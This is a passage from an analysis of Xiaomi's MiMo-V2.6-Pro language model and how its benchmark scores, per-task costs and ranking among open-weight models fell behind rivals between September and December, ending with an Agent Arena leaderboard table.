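A model's effort setting affects its score more on version 5 than on version 4.3. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 10 points between its lowest and highest settings on version 4.3 and 20 on version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap grew from 20 points to 29. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max effort, which cost ten times as much.

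This could have hurt MiMo-V2.6-Pro's standing. Artificial Analysis lists it as a reasoning model without giving an effort level. If Xiaomi's single setting is equivalent to moderate effort, rivals run at max effort would have gained on it when the tests began to reward longer work.

The available figures don't suggest that the model stopped especially early. In December it took 36.1 minutes per task, which would be about 110,000 tokens at the 51 tokens per second measured in September, although some of that time was spent processing input. Artificial Analysis reports averages of about 99,000 output tokens per task for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 150,000 for Inkling 2 Small. Differences in effort may explain some of its gap to the best models, but probably not why Gemini 3.8 Flash moved ahead.

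### What happened to the price advantage

MiMo-V2.6-Pro was still cheap in December, at $0.26 per task on version 5.0.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $7.77 on version 5.0.1, roughly 30 times as much, and Inkling 2 Small cost $1.18.

But better models had also become cheaper. In September, getting OpenAI's best score cost 25 times as much as using Xiaomi's model. On version 5, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, at least 24 points more than MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and cost $1.27 per task, about five times as much.

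DeepSeek's update competed more directly with MiMo-V2.6-Pro because it was also an open-weight model, and it had a higher score. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists it at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, compared with $0.435 and $0.87 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Xiaomi's very low price for cached input may still have made its model cheaper on long agentic tasks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was much more expensive than either, at $2 for input and $10 for output.

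### The standings in December

Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with a score of 58 on 27 October, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead a day later. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 at max effort, so the top score in December was at least 65. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was more than 33 points behind.

Xiaomi's model was fifth at best among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines had at first sold Inkling 2 Small only as a proprietary model, but Raschka lists the weights of a model with the same size and planned license, dated 12 November.

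Stronger open-weight models may have come out since. Raschka dates Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, to 20 November and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 to 23 November, though Z.ai had not announced a license for GLM-5.4. The best open-weight score in December was therefore at least 46, the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Agent Arena showed a similar decline. These were some of the places for the week of 16 to 22 November, according to 凤凰网:

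| Place | Model | Compared with the average model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | +27.4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | +19.1% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (high) | +18.3% |
| 7 | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | +13.9% |
| 18 | Qwen4-Max (xhigh) | +7.3% |
| 21 | Hy4 | +6.1% |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (max) | +3.9% |
| 30 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | +1.1% |

Xiaomi's model dropped five places in a week, mostly because new models joined the list. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with +5.1% in early November, but Hy4 overtook it within three weeks.
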